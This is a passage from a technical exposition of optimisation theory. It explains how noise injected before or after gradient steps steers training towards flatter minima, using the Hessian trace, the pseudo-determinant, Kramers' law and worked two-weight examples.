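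The construction needs many saddle points in a particular arrangement, so it is a worst case and gives little evidence about how often ordinary networks get stuck. But the difficulty doesn't require many weights. Zuo (2020) finds exponential escape times for functions of two variables in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*.

### Which minimum the theorems guarantee

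None of these theorems specifies which minimum PGD reaches. In the two-weight example (x₁x₂ − 1)², every point on the valley floor is a second-order stationary point. A run that ends at (10, 0.1), where the trace of the Hessian is about 200, satisfies the guarantee as well as one that ends at (1, 1), where the trace is 4. Ahn and colleagues therefore treat finding a local minimum as a solved first step and begin their analysis close to the set of minima.

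The proof by Ge and colleagues depends on showing that once the weights are close to a local minimum, they will probably remain there for the rest of the run. It also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around each minimum, which excludes valleys.

Escaping a saddle point can also raise the trace. In the two-weight example, gradient descent with small steps from (1, −1) keeps x₁ = −x₂ and converges to the saddle point at the origin, where the loss is 1 and the trace is 0. A small perturbation then sends the weights towards (1, 1) or (−1, −1) with equal probability. The loss falls to 0 and the trace rises to 4. A low trace indicates flatness only at a minimum, so the higher trace doesn't mean the solution is worse.

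### Temperature and the long-run distribution

If training adds noise after each step indefinitely, the weights will eventually leave even a local minimum. How high they can climb depends on the noise and the step size, because the gradient pulls them back between perturbations.

For a single weight with loss ½λw², one step multiplies the variance v of the weight by (1 − ηλ)² and then adds σ². In the long run these effects balance:

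v = (1 − ηλ)²v + σ², so v = σ²/(ηλ(2 − ηλ)) ≈ σ²/(2ηλ)

The approximation holds when ηλ is small. The average loss above the minimum is ½λv ≈ σ²/(4η), whatever the curvature. It is half of the quantity

T = σ²/(2η)

which is called the temperature by analogy with a particle in a warm fluid. In the earlier example of a single fluctuating weight, with η = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the temperature is 0.05.

Halving the step size doubles the temperature if σ stays fixed, because each step then removes less of the accumulated noise. If we instead add noise of fixed standard deviation s to the gradient, as Jin and colleagues do, then σ = ηs and T = ηs²/2, so halving the step size halves the temperature.

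For a general loss and small steps, the long-run probability density of the weights is proportional to

exp(−L(w)/T)

This is the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics. Across a large number of runs whose weights have density p, the gradient moves the weights downhill, which gives a flow of −p∇L. The noise spreads them from crowded regions to emptier ones, which gives a flow of −T∇p. If p is proportional to exp(−L/T), then ∇p = −p∇L/T, so the second flow is +p∇L. The two flows cancel everywhere, and the density stops changing.

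This argument treats the small steps as continuous motion. It also requires the loss to rise fast enough far away for the total probability to be finite. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, work directly with discrete steps and prove that for Gaussian noise, the long-run probability of being near a set of stationary points is roughly exp(−L/T), where L is the loss there. Saddle points and maxima get exponentially less probability than some set of minima. But the theorem determines only the exponent, so it can't rank two minima with the same loss.

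### How curvature affects the weight of a basin

To compare minima of the same depth, we need the total probability of each basin, the region from which gradient descent leads to a given minimum. For an isolated minimum with loss L* and Hessian H, integrating the Gibbs density over the basin at low temperature gives a weight of

(2πT)^(n/2) · exp(−L*/T)/√det H

The determinant appears because noise with temperature T spreads the weights over a distance of about √(T/λ) along a direction with curvature λ. Multiplying these distances across all directions gives the volume in which the weights spend most of their time.

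Suppose two minima in 10 dimensions are equally deep, but every Hessian eigenvalue is four times as large at the second as at the first. The first basin is then twice as wide in each direction, so in the long run the weights would spend 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much time there as in the second. If these are the only two minima, that is 99.9% of the time.

The trace also favours the flatter minimum in this case, but the two measures can disagree. In the earlier comparison, the minimum with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 has a higher trace than the one with eigenvalues 2 and 2, yet it gets twice the long-run weight if both are equally deep. Noise after the step favours the minimum with the larger volume, even if it is sharper as measured by the trace.

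A wide minimum can also be more probable than a deeper, narrower one. In the 10-dimensional example, the sharper minimum would need to be deeper by T·ln 1,024, or about 6.9T, to have the same probability as the flatter one. *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (Zhang, Saxe and colleagues, 2018) derives the same trade-off for the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the training data, with the number of weights per training example in the role of temperature.

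### How long it takes to cross a barrier

The Gibbs distribution describes the long run but not how long that is. To get from one isolated minimum to another, the weights have to climb over the barrier between them, usually at its lowest point, which is a saddle point. Kramers' law, which comes from the theory of chemical reactions, gives the average time. In the notation of Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, adapted to losses, it is

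(2π/|λ₁|) · √(|det H(saddle)|/det H(minimum)) · exp(ΔL/T)

Here ΔL is the height of the barrier above the starting minimum and λ₁ is the negative eigenvalue at the saddle point. One step advances time by η, so dividing the average time by η gives the average number of steps. Berglund notes that a full proof appeared only in 2004, more than sixty years after the formula.

The barrier height is in the exponent, while the curvature at the minimum enters only through the determinants. For example, the loss ¼x⁴ − ½x² has minima at −1 and 1, with curvature 2, and a barrier of height 0.25 between them, with curvature −1 at the top. For η = 0.01, the formula gives:

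| σ | T | Barrier height divided by T | Average steps to cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.032 | 0.05 | 5 | 66,000 |
| 0.022 | 0.025 | 10 | 9.8 million |
| 0.016 | 0.0125 | 20 | 216 billion |

Halving the noise from 0.032 to 0.016 makes the crossing take about three million times as long. Making the starting minimum four times as curved, with the same barrier, would only halve the crossing time.

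The crossing time also varies widely from run to run. At low temperature it has a nearly exponential distribution, so a run that has gone a long time without crossing is no more likely to cross soon than one that has just started. If the average crossing time is a million steps, about 10% of runs cross in the first 105,000 steps and 37% take more than a million.

In *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025), Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues tested the exponential dependence on a two-dimensional function with three minima. They ran gradient descent with isotropic Gaussian noise 500 times for each of several step sizes, starting near the middle minimum, and counted the steps to the global minimum on one side. The average grew exponentially with 1/η, as predicted. Some runs first fall into the minimum on the other side, which is deeper than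 the starting one, and take so long to climb out that they dominate the average. So in their formula, which is exp(ΔL/T) when the noise is converted to weight noise, ΔL is not the barrier that a run faces at the start.

### Why the preference for wide basins may not appear in training

Kramers' law explains the 1,024-fold preference. If the same saddle point connects both 10-dimensional minima, the barrier and the saddle's curvature are the same in both directions. The only difference is the determinant at the starting minimum, so leaving the flatter minimum takes 1,024 times as long. The long-run weights reflect these waiting times and appear only after a run has crossed the barrier repeatedly.

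Suppose all the eigenvalues are 1 at the flatter minimum and 4 at the sharper one. The saddle point has one eigenvalue of −1 and nine of 2, and the barrier is 20T high. With η = 0.01, leaving the sharper minimum takes 6.7 billion steps on average, and leaving the flatter one takes 6.9 trillion. A run of a million steps that starts in the sharper basin has only about a 1 in 6,700 chance of leaving it.

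The final basin then depends almost entirely on the start of training. If the weights begin at the saddle point between the two minima, small noise sends them to either side with a probability of about one half. This probability depends on the slope of the loss near the saddle point, not on the width of the basins beyond it. Among many such runs, about half would end at the sharper minimum, although its long-run probability is only 0.1%.

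Stronger noise speeds up the crossing, but it also raises the loss by about T/2 for every curved direction. With a thousand such directions and a barrier 20T high, the average loss would be 500T above the minimum, or 25 times the height of the barrier. Lowering the noise at the end of training removes this excess, but the weights have to cross the barrier before the temperature gets too low.

The 10-dimensional example may understate how much curvature matters in a large network. If a thousand eigenvalues differ by a factor of four between two minima, the ratio of the long-run weights is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, equivalent to a difference in depth of about 693T. The determinants can then matter as much as the barrier height, and a formula derived for low temperature and a fixed number of parameters may no longer be accurate. Large networks could therefore leave sharp basins much sooner than expected from the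 barrier height alone, although this depends on the curvature at the saddle points, which is rarely known.

These times apply when noise is added after the gradient step. Noise added before the gradient is computed causes much smaller fluctuations around a minimum when ηλ is small, so at the same σ it is far less likely to carry the weights over a barrier.

Kramers' law also requires isolated minima. Berglund points out that the formula fails if the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, because the predicted time becomes zero or infinite. In a valley of minima, most eigenvalues can be zero, and the weights can move along the valley floor without crossing a barrier. Noise can therefore change the sharpness of the solution within a valley long before it carries the weights to a separate basin.

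## What happens when the weights are perturbed before the gradient is computed?

When noise perturbs the weights before each gradient is computed, the weights drift along the floor of the loss valley towards flatter minima, even though the perturbations average to zero and are not kept in the weights.

The two-weight loss (x₁x₂ − 1)² shows why. Suppose the weights are at the minimum (10, 0.1), and the noise shifts x₂ up or down by 0.1 with equal probability. The slope along x₁ is 2(x₁x₂ − 1)x₂, which is 0.4 after an upward shift to x₂ = 0.2 and 0 after a downward shift to x₂ = 0. The average slope is 0.2, although the slope at the minimum is zero. Gradient descent therefore lowers x₁, the larger weight, which leads towards the flattest minimum at (1, 1).

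### The average step

The same calculation works for any smooth loss. Write ∂ᵢ for the derivative with respect to weight i. Expanding the gradient at the perturbed weights gives

∂ᵢL(w + ξ) ≈ ∂ᵢL(w) + Σⱼ ∂ᵢⱼL(w)ξⱼ + ½ Σⱼₖ ∂ᵢⱼₖL(w)ξⱼξₖ

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second averages to zero because ξ has mean zero. In the third, only the terms with j = k remain, as in the derivation of the average rise in the loss, which leaves (σ²/2) Σⱼ ∂ᵢⱼⱼL. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so this is the derivative with respect to weight i of (σ²/2) Σⱼ ∂ⱼⱼL. That last sum is the trace of the Hessian. Therefore

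average step ≈ −η∇(L(w) + (σ²/2)·Tr H(w))

Orvieto and colleagues show that, on average, the method descends the loss plus a penalty on the trace of the Hessian. A larger σ makes the penalty stronger. The method needs only one ordinary gradient at a perturbed point, whereas computing the gradient of the trace directly would require third derivatives of the loss.

The trace penalty is an approximation for small σ. For noise of any size, the average of ∇L(w + ξ) is exactly the gradient of the smoothed loss, which is the average of L(w + ξ). When the noise is about as wide as a basin, smoothing can do more than penalise the trace. It can remove the basin, so that training with small steps passes through it. For example, the one-weight loss ½x² + 0.1(1 − cos 10x) has minima at 0 and near ±0.57. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 shrinks the cosine in the smoothed loss to about 1% of its size, so only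 the minimum at 0 remains.

A single step is very different from the average step. At (10, 0.1) with σ = 0.1, the second term of the expansion, Hξ, has a typical size of 20, while the gradient of the penalty has a size of 0.2. But Hξ has no component along the valley floor, because the floor directions are eigenvectors of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero. Hξ pushes the weights randomly up the valley walls, and the loss gradient brings them back. Movement along the floor comes from the third term, whose average has a definite direction.

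*Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* introduces a variant that averages the gradients at w + ξ and w − ξ, so that the terms Hξ and −Hξ cancel while the third term stays the same. The steps have the same average but vary less, and each one requires a second gradient. The earlier calculation with x₂ shifted by ±0.1 used such a pair.

### Fast descent, then slow drift

Far from the valley, the gradient of L is much larger than that of the penalty, so the weights follow nearly the same path as in plain gradient descent. This phase takes on the order of 1/η steps. On the valley floor, the gradient of L is zero, and only the penalty's gradient moves the weights. It is smaller than the gradient of L in the first phase by a factor of about σ², so this drift takes on the order of 1/(ησ²) steps. With σ = 0.1, the second phase is roughly a hundred times as long as the first.

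The gradient of the trace usually points partly off the floor. At (10, 0.1), with σ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the penalty lowers x₁ by 0.0002 per step, which makes the product x₁x₂ slightly less than 1. The loss gradient then raises x₂ until the product is almost 1 again, so only the movement along the floor accumulates.

Shalova and colleagues turn this picture into a limit theorem. Let both η and σ shrink to zero, and assign step k the time s = ησ²k. The path of the weights then converges to the solution of

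dw/ds = −P∇(½·Tr H(w)), with w on the valley floor

where P keeps only the component along the floor. The path begins at the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the starting weights, and from there it descends the trace as steeply as the valley allows. The limit contains no randomness, because the drift is so slow that the noise of many steps averages out. Each step advances the drift by ησ², so halving the step size makes it take twice as many steps, and halving σ makes it take four times as many. (In the same framework, some other kinds of noise act only at the slower rate η²σ².)

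The theorem requires the minima to form a smooth surface on which the Hessian always has the same number of non-zero eigenvalues, all above some positive constant. Gaussian noise satisfies the theorem's conditions on the perturbations if the loss doesn't grow too fast. The loss of a network with ReLU units isn't smooth everywhere, so the result applies only inside regions where it is. The theorem also describes a limit and gives no error bound for a particular η and σ.

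The drift towards a lower trace depends on the noise being equally strong in every weight. Shalova and colleagues also analyse noise that multiplies each weight by 1 + ξᵢ, so that larger weights get larger perturbations. Movement along the valley then reduces half the sum of wᵢ²∂ᵢᵢL, one of the rescaling-invariant measures described earlier. In the two-weight example, this measure is the same everywhere on the valley floor, so a run that reaches (10, 0.1) does not drift away from it, whereas isotropic noise moves the weights from there to (1, 1).

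### The two-weight example, solved exactly

For the two-weight loss, averaging over independent perturbations of both weights gives the smoothed loss without any approximation:

(x₁x₂ − 1)² + σ²(x₁² + x₂²) + σ⁴

The middle term is the trace penalty, and σ⁴ is a constant. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

(x₁x₂ − 1)x₂ = −σ²x₁ and (x₁x₂ − 1)x₁ = −σ²x₂

One solution is the origin, which remains a saddle point if σ is below 1. The others are x₁ = x₂ = ±√(1 − σ²), and these two points are the only minima of the smoothed loss, while the original loss had two curves of minima. With σ = 0.1, the two minima are about ±(0.995, 0.995). If σ is 1 or more, the penalty is strong enough to make the origin the only minimum, so training would produce a model that always outputs 0.

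The speed of the drift follows from the imbalance x₁² − x₂², which plain gradient flow conserves. Gradient flow on the smoothed loss changes the two squares as follows:

d(x₁²)/dt = −4(x₁x₂ − 1)x₁x₂ − 4σ²x₁²

d(x₂²)/dt = −4(x₁x₂ − 1)x₁x₂ − 4σ²x₂²

Subtracting cancels the first terms, which come from the original loss, and leaves

d(x₁² − x₂²)/dt = −4σ²(x₁² − x₂²)

The imbalance therefore decays exponentially at rate 4σ² per unit of time. One step advances time by η, so with σ = 0.1 and η = 0.001 the imbalance shrinks by 0.004% per step and halves about every 17,300 steps. The limit theorem gives the same rate, since projecting the gradient of the trace onto the curve x₁x₂ = 1 makes the imbalance decay as exp(−4s), with s = ησ²k.

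A run that starts at (10, 0.1) would move along the valley floor like this:

| Steps | Weights | Imbalance | Trace of the Hessian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (10, 0.1) | 100 | 200 |
| 17,300 | (7.07, 0.14) | 50 | 100 |
| 50,000 | (3.69, 0.27) | 13.5 | 27.4 |
| 100,000 | (1.51, 0.66) | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 150,000 | (1.06, 0.94) | 0.25 | 4.03 |

Plain gradient descent would stay at (10, 0.1). The table uses the formula for small steps. With η = 0.001, the finite step size makes the imbalance shrink about a tenth faster than in the table near (10, 0.1), where the curvature is high, and the difference becomes negligible further along.

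The weights end slightly off the valley floor because the penalty pulls both of them towards zero until the slope of the loss balances it. At (0.995, 0.995) the product is 0.99 instead of 1, so the original loss is 0.0001. In general, the displacement is proportional to σ² and the resulting loss to σ⁴.

Switching the noise off removes this bias and leaves plain gradient descent. With η = 0.001, gradient descent shrinks the gap between 0.995 and 1 by about 0.4% per step, so most of the gap disappears within a thousand steps. It also very nearly conserves the imbalance, so a run that stops the noise halfway along the valley converges to a nearby point on the valley floor and keeps the lower trace it has reached.

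Liu and colleagues ran this example 50 times with σ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, starting from (3, 5), and got very similar results each time. For the first 30 to 40 steps, training with noise behaved like plain gradient descent. The weights became less equal as the ratio x₁²/x₂² fell from 0.36 to around 0.004, close to the value predicted by conservation of the imbalance. Plain gradient descent then stopped, while the noisy run moved along the valley until the ratio reached 1. The formula gives a half-life of about 6,900 steps for the imbalance at these settings.

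### The same method in different coordinates

Anticorrelated noise produces the same drift because, as shown earlier, the substitution z = w − ξ turns it into the same method. Everything above therefore applies to z, the weights without their current perturbation. The noise doesn't accumulate because each step subtracts the previous perturbation. Over ten thousand steps with σ = 0.01, the added noise sums to the last perturbation minus the first, or about 0.014 in each weight, compared with 1 for independent noise.

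The recorded weights w still include one perturbation, which can raise the measured loss. In the two-weight example with σ = 0.1, the average loss near the end of training is about 0.02 at w and about 0.0001 at z.

Orvieto and colleagues also prove a convergence result for a fixed noise level. Their Theorem 2.1 assumes that the noise in each weight is +σ or −σ with equal probability, that the loss has a lower bound and four continuous derivatives, and that its third derivatives don't change too abruptly. Write L̃ = L + (σ²/2)·Tr H for the penalised loss. With a step size of order ε/σ², and after at least on the order of σ²/ε² steps, the expected average of ‖∇L̃(z)‖² over the run is at most

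O(ε) + O(σ³)

The first term becomes as small as desired with smaller steps and a longer run. The second remains however long the run is. (It was missing from the first version of the paper because of a mistake in the proof.)

This second term is too large for the theorem to show that the weights drift along the valley floor. On the floor ∇L vanishes, so ‖∇L̃‖² is (σ⁴/4)·‖∇Tr H‖². For small σ, this is less than a constant times σ³ everywhere on a bounded stretch of the floor, so a run that reached the floor and stopped could satisfy the bound even at a sharp minimum. The theorem does confirm that the weights approach stationary points of the penalised loss up to a small error. Apart from a proof for one simple model loss, the "widening valley", the stronger support for the drift comes from the limit theorem of Shalova and colleagues.

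### What counts as a flat minimum, and how long it takes to find one

Proving how many steps the drift needs requires a definition of where it should end. That definition has to compare the trace only among points on the valley floor. Requiring a minimum of both the loss and the trace over all weights doesn't work, because the trace can be lowest at a saddle point, as in the two-weight example.

Ahn and colleagues define flat minima using a map Φ, which sends each point w to the minimum that gradient flow reaches from it. They call w a flat local minimum if it is a local minimum of the loss and the gradient of Tr H(Φ(w))/n is zero there, where n is the number of weights. Moving w slightly off the set of minima hardly changes Φ(w), so this gradient measures only how the trace changes along that set. An approximate version, the (ε, ε′)-flat minimum, requires w to lie within ε of Φ(w) and the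 same gradient to have length at most ε′ at Φ(w).

At (10, 0.1) the gradient has a length of about 20. For ε = 0.01 and ε′ = 0.1, the qualifying points on the positive branch lie between roughly (1.018, 0.983) and (0.983, 1.018).

This definition is local and in some respects weak. A point where the trace is highest along the valley also has zero gradient, and so does every isolated minimum, however sharp. A valley may contain several flat minima with different traces, and an algorithm that follows the gradient will usually find a nearby one.

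Their algorithm starts close to the set of minima and repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the gradient ∇L(w). If its length is above a threshold, take an ordinary gradient step.
2. Otherwise, draw a random direction g of length 1 and compute the gradient at w + ρg, where ρ is a small fixed distance.
3. Remove from this second gradient its component along ∇L(w), and call the rest v.
4. Update w ← w − η(∇L(w) + v).

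The vector v is the gradient computed after adding random noise of fixed length ρ to the weights, with its component along ∇L(w) removed. Removing this component ensures that v doesn't oppose the descent of the loss to first order. The noise in each of the n weights has variance ρ²/n, so the average of v is approximately ρ²/(2n) times the gradient of Tr H, also without its component along ∇L(w). The algorithm returns one of the visited points at random.

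Ahn and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns an (ε, √ε)-flat minimum with high probability after O(ε⁻³) steps. As long as the gradient of the trace along the set of minima is longer than √ε, each step lowers the trace divided by n by about ηρ² times the squared length of this gradient. The proof uses a step size η and a ρ² that are both of order ε, and the squared length is at least ε, so the decrease per step is of order ε³. Since the trace can't be negative at a minimum, there can be at most on the order of ε⁻³ such steps.

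Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by eight. Finding an approximate local minimum takes on the order of ε⁻² steps, up to logarithmic factors, under the assumptions that Ahn and colleagues cite, so the search along the valley is the slower part in the worst-case analysis too. The result requires a loss with four continuous derivatives near its minima.

A second algorithm in the same paper is more efficient because it perturbs the weights along the gradient of a single training example instead of in a random direction. It then computes that example's gradient at the perturbed point. Near a minimum that fits all the data, these gradients point in directions of high curvature, which a random perturbation mostly misses. For large n, the bound on the number of steps falls to the order of ε⁻²/n. Part of this advantage comes from comparing perturbations of equal length, whereas isotropic noise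 with a fixed σ per weight gets longer as n grows.

### Factorising a matrix

Liu and colleagues prove convergence for a larger version of the two-weight problem. The model has a vector x with p entries and a vector y with q entries, and has to make the matrix xyᵀ, whose entries are the products xᵢyⱼ, equal to a given matrix M. The loss is

½‖xyᵀ − M‖²

which is half the sum of the squared errors over all pq entries. The matrix has the form M = uvᵀ, where u and v have length 1. Multiplying x by a number and dividing y by it leaves xyᵀ unchanged, so the minima again form a valley.

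The proof perturbs both vectors with Gaussian noise before each gradient computation, with the same expected squared length σ² for each vector. The smoothed loss then has two minima, at ±√(1 − σ²)(u, v), and its only other stationary point is a saddle at the origin. From any starting point, with high probability, the weights come within ε of a balanced solution, in which x and y have equal length. This takes on the order of

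(1/(ησ²)) · log(1/η) · log(1/δ)

steps, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The noise and the step size have to be small enough for the chosen ε. Up to the logarithms, this is the time that the limit theorem predicts for the drift. Unlike that theorem, the result also covers the descent into the valley and the escape from saddle points on the way, but only for this problem.

The balanced solution isn't always the flattest as measured by the trace of the Hessian. The trace here is q‖x‖² + p‖y‖², which is lowest on the valley floor when ‖x‖/‖y‖ = √(p/q). With p = 20 and q = 30, the sizes in one of the paper's experiments, the flattest solution has a ratio of 0.82 and a trace of 49.0, against 50 for the balanced one. The method reaches the balanced solution because it adds the same total noise to both vectors. This noise isn't isotropic when the vectors have different numbers of entries,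 since each entry of the smaller vector gets more. By a more general lemma in the paper, the ratio of the vectors' norms at the smoothed minima equals the ratio of the typical norms of their noise. Isotropic noise makes this ratio √(p/q), so it favours the solution with the lowest trace.

The experiments agree with this lemma, and the noise, rather than the start or the step sizes, determined which minimum the noisy method found. Across 100 runs with equal total noise, the noisy method ended at balanced solutions from both small and larger random starts, while plain gradient descent gave widely varying results when it began from the larger ones. Giving x half the step size of y made plain gradient descent end near a ratio of √0.5, but the noisy method still reached a ratio of 1. Halving the noise variance in x instead moved the noisy method's ratio to √0.5.

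For matrices of higher rank, Liu and colleagues describe the smoothed loss but don't prove how long training takes. The singular values of M measure its strength along its principal directions, and its rank is the number of them that aren't zero. At every minimum of the smoothed loss, the product of the two factors is M with each singular value reduced by the same amount. For isotropic noise this amount is σ²√(pq). In the two-weight example, p = q = 1, so the product shifts from 1 to 1 − σ². All other stationary points are saddles with a direction of negative curvature.

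### When different minima compute different functions

In these factorisation problems every minimum produces the same matrix M, so the noise only affects how M is written as a product. In matrix sensing, however, the training data are a limited number of linear measurements of M, such as weighted sums of its entries. Many different matrices can fit these measurements, so the trace penalty can change the model's predictions.

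For example, if a single product x₁x₂ equals m, the trace 2(x₁² + x₂²) is at least 4|m|, with equality when the two weights have equal size. Once the weights are balanced, a penalty on the trace is therefore a penalty on |m|, the size of the product. For matrices, the corresponding quantity is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Statisticians often penalise it to find low-rank matrices, because the penalty reduces all singular values by the same amount and sets the smallest ones to zero. The smoothed minima of Liu and colleagues show this equal reduction.

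*Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* shows that, in matrix sensing with more weights than necessary, penalising the trace of the Hessian is equivalent to penalising the nuclear norm. Adding noise to the weights before computing the gradient should therefore favour solutions with small singular values, even though the loss has no term that penalises large ones. Any benefit on new data depends on the true matrix having low rank.

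### The same bias without gradients

The trace penalty appears even when training never computes a gradient. Gradient-free, or zeroth-order, optimisation estimates the slope from differences in the loss. Its main use in large language models is to save memory during fine-tuning, because it doesn't need to store the intermediate results from which backpropagation computes the gradient. The standard method draws a random Gaussian vector u, with variance 1 in each weight, and uses the update

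w ← w − η · ((L(w + σu) − L(w − σu))/(2σ)) · u

If the loss is higher at w + σu than at w − σu, the weights move in the direction −u, and otherwise in the direction u.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, show that this method has the same bias as noise before the gradient. Expanding the two losses leaves only the odd terms in their difference:

(L(w + σu) − L(w − σu))/(2σ) ≈ Σⱼ ∂ⱼL·uⱼ + (σ²/6) Σⱼₖₗ ∂ⱼₖₗL·uⱼuₖuₗ

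Multiplying by uᵢ and averaging turns the first term into ∂ᵢL. In the second term, the product uᵢuⱼuₖuₗ has a non-zero average only if the indices match in pairs. The index i can pair with any of the other three, and each pairing contributes Σⱼ ∂ᵢⱼⱼL, so the term becomes (σ²/2)·∂ᵢTr H. The average step is therefore again −η∇(L + (σ²/2)·Tr H). Without the small-σ approximation, the average step is exactly a gradient descent step on the smoothed loss.

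For the loss ½(yᵀz − 1)², where yᵀz is the dot product of the vectors y and z, Zhang and colleagues prove that the average imbalance decays at the rate 2σ² when the steps are very small. The factor ½ in the loss makes this half the rate in the two-weight example. In their simulation with 100 entries in each vector, the trace fell when σ was 0.1 but stayed almost constant when σ approached zero, although the updates still went in random directions. In this test, random steps lowered the trace only when the method evaluated the loss some distance away from the current weights.

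They also prove a bound on the number of steps, using a stronger definition of flatness than the one above. Here, a flat minimum has the lowest Hessian trace among all minimisers of the loss, which rules out merely local solutions. For a loss on n weights, after on the order of n⁴/ε² steps, the method gets within ε of this lowest trace on average, and the loss comes within order ε/n² of its minimum.

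The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and convex, so it doesn't cover neural networks or even the two-weight example. The guarantee also includes a factor of n⁴, which is 10²⁴ for a million weights, so it is useless at the scale where people use the method. Zhang and colleagues point out that their argument could be extended to noise added before the gradient is computed, but they leave the details to future work.

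In their tests on convex problems, they trained two kinds of linear classifier with 10,000 weights on datasets of 6,414 and 9,888 examples, so there were more weights than examples. Gradient-free training reduced the loss more slowly than plain gradient descent, but reached a comparable loss and accuracy with a consistently lower Hessian trace. The lower trace did not clearly improve accuracy in these tests.

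## What happens when independent noise is added after each step?

When every perturbation stays in the weights, isotropic noise makes them take a random walk along the valley floor and drift towards minima whose Hessian has a smaller pseudo-determinant. Neither movement depends on the trace, and together they increase it in many valleys.

The update is w ← w − η∇L(w) + ξ. Since the noise ξ averages to zero, the average step from any point is an ordinary gradient step, with no penalty on the trace of the Hessian or anything else. If training favors one minimum over another, it must be because the fluctuating weights spend more time in some regions than in others.

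### The random walk and the drift

The gradient is zero along the valley floor, so it doesn't correct perturbations in those directions. After k steps they add up to a displacement with standard deviation σ√k in each floor direction. When noise moves the weights off the floor, the gradient pulls them back, and their distance from the floor settles into a steady fluctuation.

The Gibbs distribution shows what the fluctuation does. Let s be the position along the floor and y the displacement across it, in the m curved directions. Near the floor, the loss above its minimum is about ½yᵀH(s)y, where H(s) is the Hessian in those directions. The long-run density is proportional to exp(−L/T), with temperature T = σ²/(2η). Integrating over y gives the density at position s:

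∫ exp(−yᵀH(s)y/(2T)) dy = (2πT)^(m/2)/√(det₊H(s))

Here det₊H is the pseudo-determinant. The factor in front is the same everywhere on the floor, so the density along the floor is proportional to (det₊H)^(−½). This does not depend on the temperature, so stronger noise does not change the relative density of different minima on the floor.

A pure random walk would spread evenly over the floor. To produce an uneven density p, it needs a drift. The noise spreads the weights from crowded places to emptier ones, with a flow of −(σ²/2)∇p per step, and the drift has to cancel this flow. It must therefore equal (σ²/2)∇ln p. Substituting the density above gives

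average drift per step = −(σ²/4)·∇ln det₊H

with the gradient taken along the floor.

The same result follows from the individual steps. Take one curved direction with loss ½λ(s)y². The slope along the floor is ½λ′(s)y², which is zero on the floor itself but not beside it. The weights are usually beside it, at an average squared distance of σ²/(2ηλ). The average movement along the floor is therefore

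−η · ½λ′ · σ²/(2ηλ) = −(σ²/4)·λ′/λ

and λ′/λ is the derivative of ln λ. With several curved directions the logarithms add up to ln det₊H.

If the noise only perturbs the point at which the gradient is computed, the perturbation across the valley has variance σ² regardless of curvature. The movement is then −(ησ²/2)λ′, without the division by λ, and summing over directions gives the trace. The results differ only because, when noise is added after each step, the iterate fluctuates less along steep directions. Halving a curvature of 1,000 lowers the trace ten thousand times as much as halving a curvature of 0.1, but either change halves the pseudo-determinant.

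The random walk also hides the drift over short distances. If ln det₊H changes at a rate g along the floor, the drift covers kσ²g/4 in k steps, while the random walk covers about σ√k. The drift exceeds the random walk only beyond a distance of 4/g, over which the pseudo-determinant changes by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. This distance doesn't depend on σ or η. Weaker noise slows both movements by the same factor, so it doesn't make the drift easier to distinguish from the random walk.

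### The limit theorem and its coefficient

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) formalizes this picture as a limit theorem. The paper adds noise to the gradient, so the learning rate η multiplies it, and lets η shrink to zero with the noise fixed. Reaching the valley takes on the order of 1/η steps, as it does when noise is added before the gradient is computed, and moving along the valley floor takes on the order of 1/η².

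The proof builds on a 1991 theorem by Katzenberger. It tracks Φ(w), the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the weights w, instead of w itself. Gradient steps barely change Φ(w) because they follow the same flow, so nearly all of its movement comes from the noise. To first order, a perturbation moves Φ(w) by its component along the floor, which produces the random walk. To second order, the noise has two average effects. Noise across the valley produces the drift, and noise along the floor produces a correction that keeps the random walk on the floor where the floor bends. Li and colleagues show that this correction depends only on the shape of the floor, so it can't favour flat minima over sharp ones.

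In their Corollary 5.1, the limit under isotropic noise is Brownian motion (the continuous version of a random walk) on the set of minima, plus a drift down the gradient of ln det₊H. The result requires a loss with three continuous derivatives and a smooth set of local minima on which the Hessian has the same rank everywhere. Gradient flow from nearby points must lead to this set, and the limiting process must not leave it.

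For noise of variance 1 per unit of time, the derivation above gives a drift coefficient of ¼, but the corollary has ½ because its proof leaves out a factor of ½. The general theorem in the same paper also gives ¼ for this noise. Shalova and colleagues repeat the ½ in their version of the corollary, but they use ¼ for the resulting descent in one of their simulations, where the noise acts only across the valley. The two-weight example below gives an independent check.

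Two years earlier, *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* showed that isotropic noise lowers the pseudo-determinant on average, again with a factor of ¼. But the noise there acts only in the curved directions, so there is no random walk. The derivation also assumes that these directions hardly turn as the weights move.

The paper tests the prediction on a loss with four weights, built so that the trace and the pseudo-determinant change in opposite directions:

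(4 − 2e^(−θ₃² − θ₄²))θ₁² + e^(−(θ₃ − θ₄)²)θ₂²

The valley floor is the plane θ₁ = θ₂ = 0. At its centre, the Hessian's two non-zero eigenvalues are 4 and 2, so the trace is 6 and the pseudo-determinant (the product of the non-zero eigenvalues) is 8. At θ₃ = 0.59 and θ₄ = −0.59, the eigenvalues are about 6 and 0.5, so the trace is higher, at about 6.5, but the pseudo-determinant is lower, at about 3. In the simulation, isotropic noise across the valley lowered the pseudo-determinant, while noise proportional to the Hessian lowered the trace.

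The paper suggests deliberately adding noise only in the curved directions to lower the pseudo-determinant. This would require knowing which directions are curved at every point of the valley. Isotropic noise can be added without knowing this, but it also causes a random walk along the valley.

### Why this noise does not balance two weights

In the two-weight loss (x₁x₂ − 1)², the flattest minima are those where the imbalance x₁² − x₂² is zero. Noise added after each step raises the averages of x₁² and x₂² by σ² each, so it doesn't change the average imbalance. Gradient steps nearly conserve the imbalance, so to leading order its average stays at its starting value.

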